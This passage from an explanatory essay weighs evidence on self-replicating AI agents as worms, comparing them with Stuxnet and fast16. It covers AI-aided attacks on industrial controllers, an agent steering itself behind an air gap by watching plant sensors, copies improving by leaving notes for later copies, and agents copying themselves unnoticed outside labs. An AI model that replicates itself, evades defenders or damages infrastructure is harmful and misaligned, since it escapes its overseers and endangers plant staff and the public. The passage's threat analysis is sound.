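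There is much less evidence that AI makes physical damage easier. None of these experiments included a controller or a motor. Claude helped Forescout's researchers adapt an attack from one controller to another within hours, but the device broke. Anthropic has worked with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, on using AI defensively to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

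Stuxnet's developers could not guide the worm behind the air gap, but an AI agent could guide itself there. It could try a small change, watch the plant's sensors and adjust. This might reduce the need for a test plant, but the agent would then make its mistakes in the real plant, where the staff could notice them. It could also learn only from what the sensors measured, and Natanz's instruments measured pressure and vibration, not how close a rotor was to breaking.

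Crude damage requires less of this knowledge, because an agent that only wanted to stop a plant could try many commands until something failed. The reassuring argument is therefore stronger against the possibility of a hidden, selective attack like Stuxnet than against that of a noisy one.

### How long it lasts

A worm with a fixed set of attacks becomes less effective as computer owners install fixes. An adaptive worm could in theory last until defenders had found every copy. It would have no stop date unless its creators included one and the copies kept it. The Anthropic team found some sign that copies can improve over time. When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate at one setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

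The longest of the Toronto runs lasted seven days, and Palisade's chain lasted less than three hours. Stuxnet's rotor-speed version spread undetected for a year among computers that people were using and updating. No published experiment shows an AI worm surviving for even a month against defenders who are looking for it. A worm that takes five days to spread to half of a small network would also give people time to disconnect computers, provided they have noticed it.

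### The programs nobody has found

All arguments from past worms are based on the worms that somebody discovered. Fast16 was built in 2005 for one secret purpose, and nobody explained it publicly until 2026.

The effect on the record could be large. With the same 1 in 10,000 chance of discovery per infected computer, a worm that stays on 100 computers has a 1 percent chance of ever being discovered, while one that reaches 100,000 is almost certain to be. If there had been 100 small worms and one large one, people would, on average, know about one of each, and they might conclude that worms with a specific goal escape half the time.

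This supports both sides, because the hidden programs may have kept to their limits, or they may have done damage that their victims blamed on faulty parts or their own mistakes. We can't tell from their number alone which was more common.

The evidence on AI has a different bias. Researchers choose which experiments to publish, and a worm that succeeds attracts more attention than one that fails. But a lack of spontaneous copying in tests is weak evidence against rare cases. If 10,000 independent runs contain no case, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million. An agent that copied itself quietly outside a laboratory would also leave no test record.

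AI may make such programs easier to recognise after the fact, as it did with fast16, but only if someone has kept a copy.
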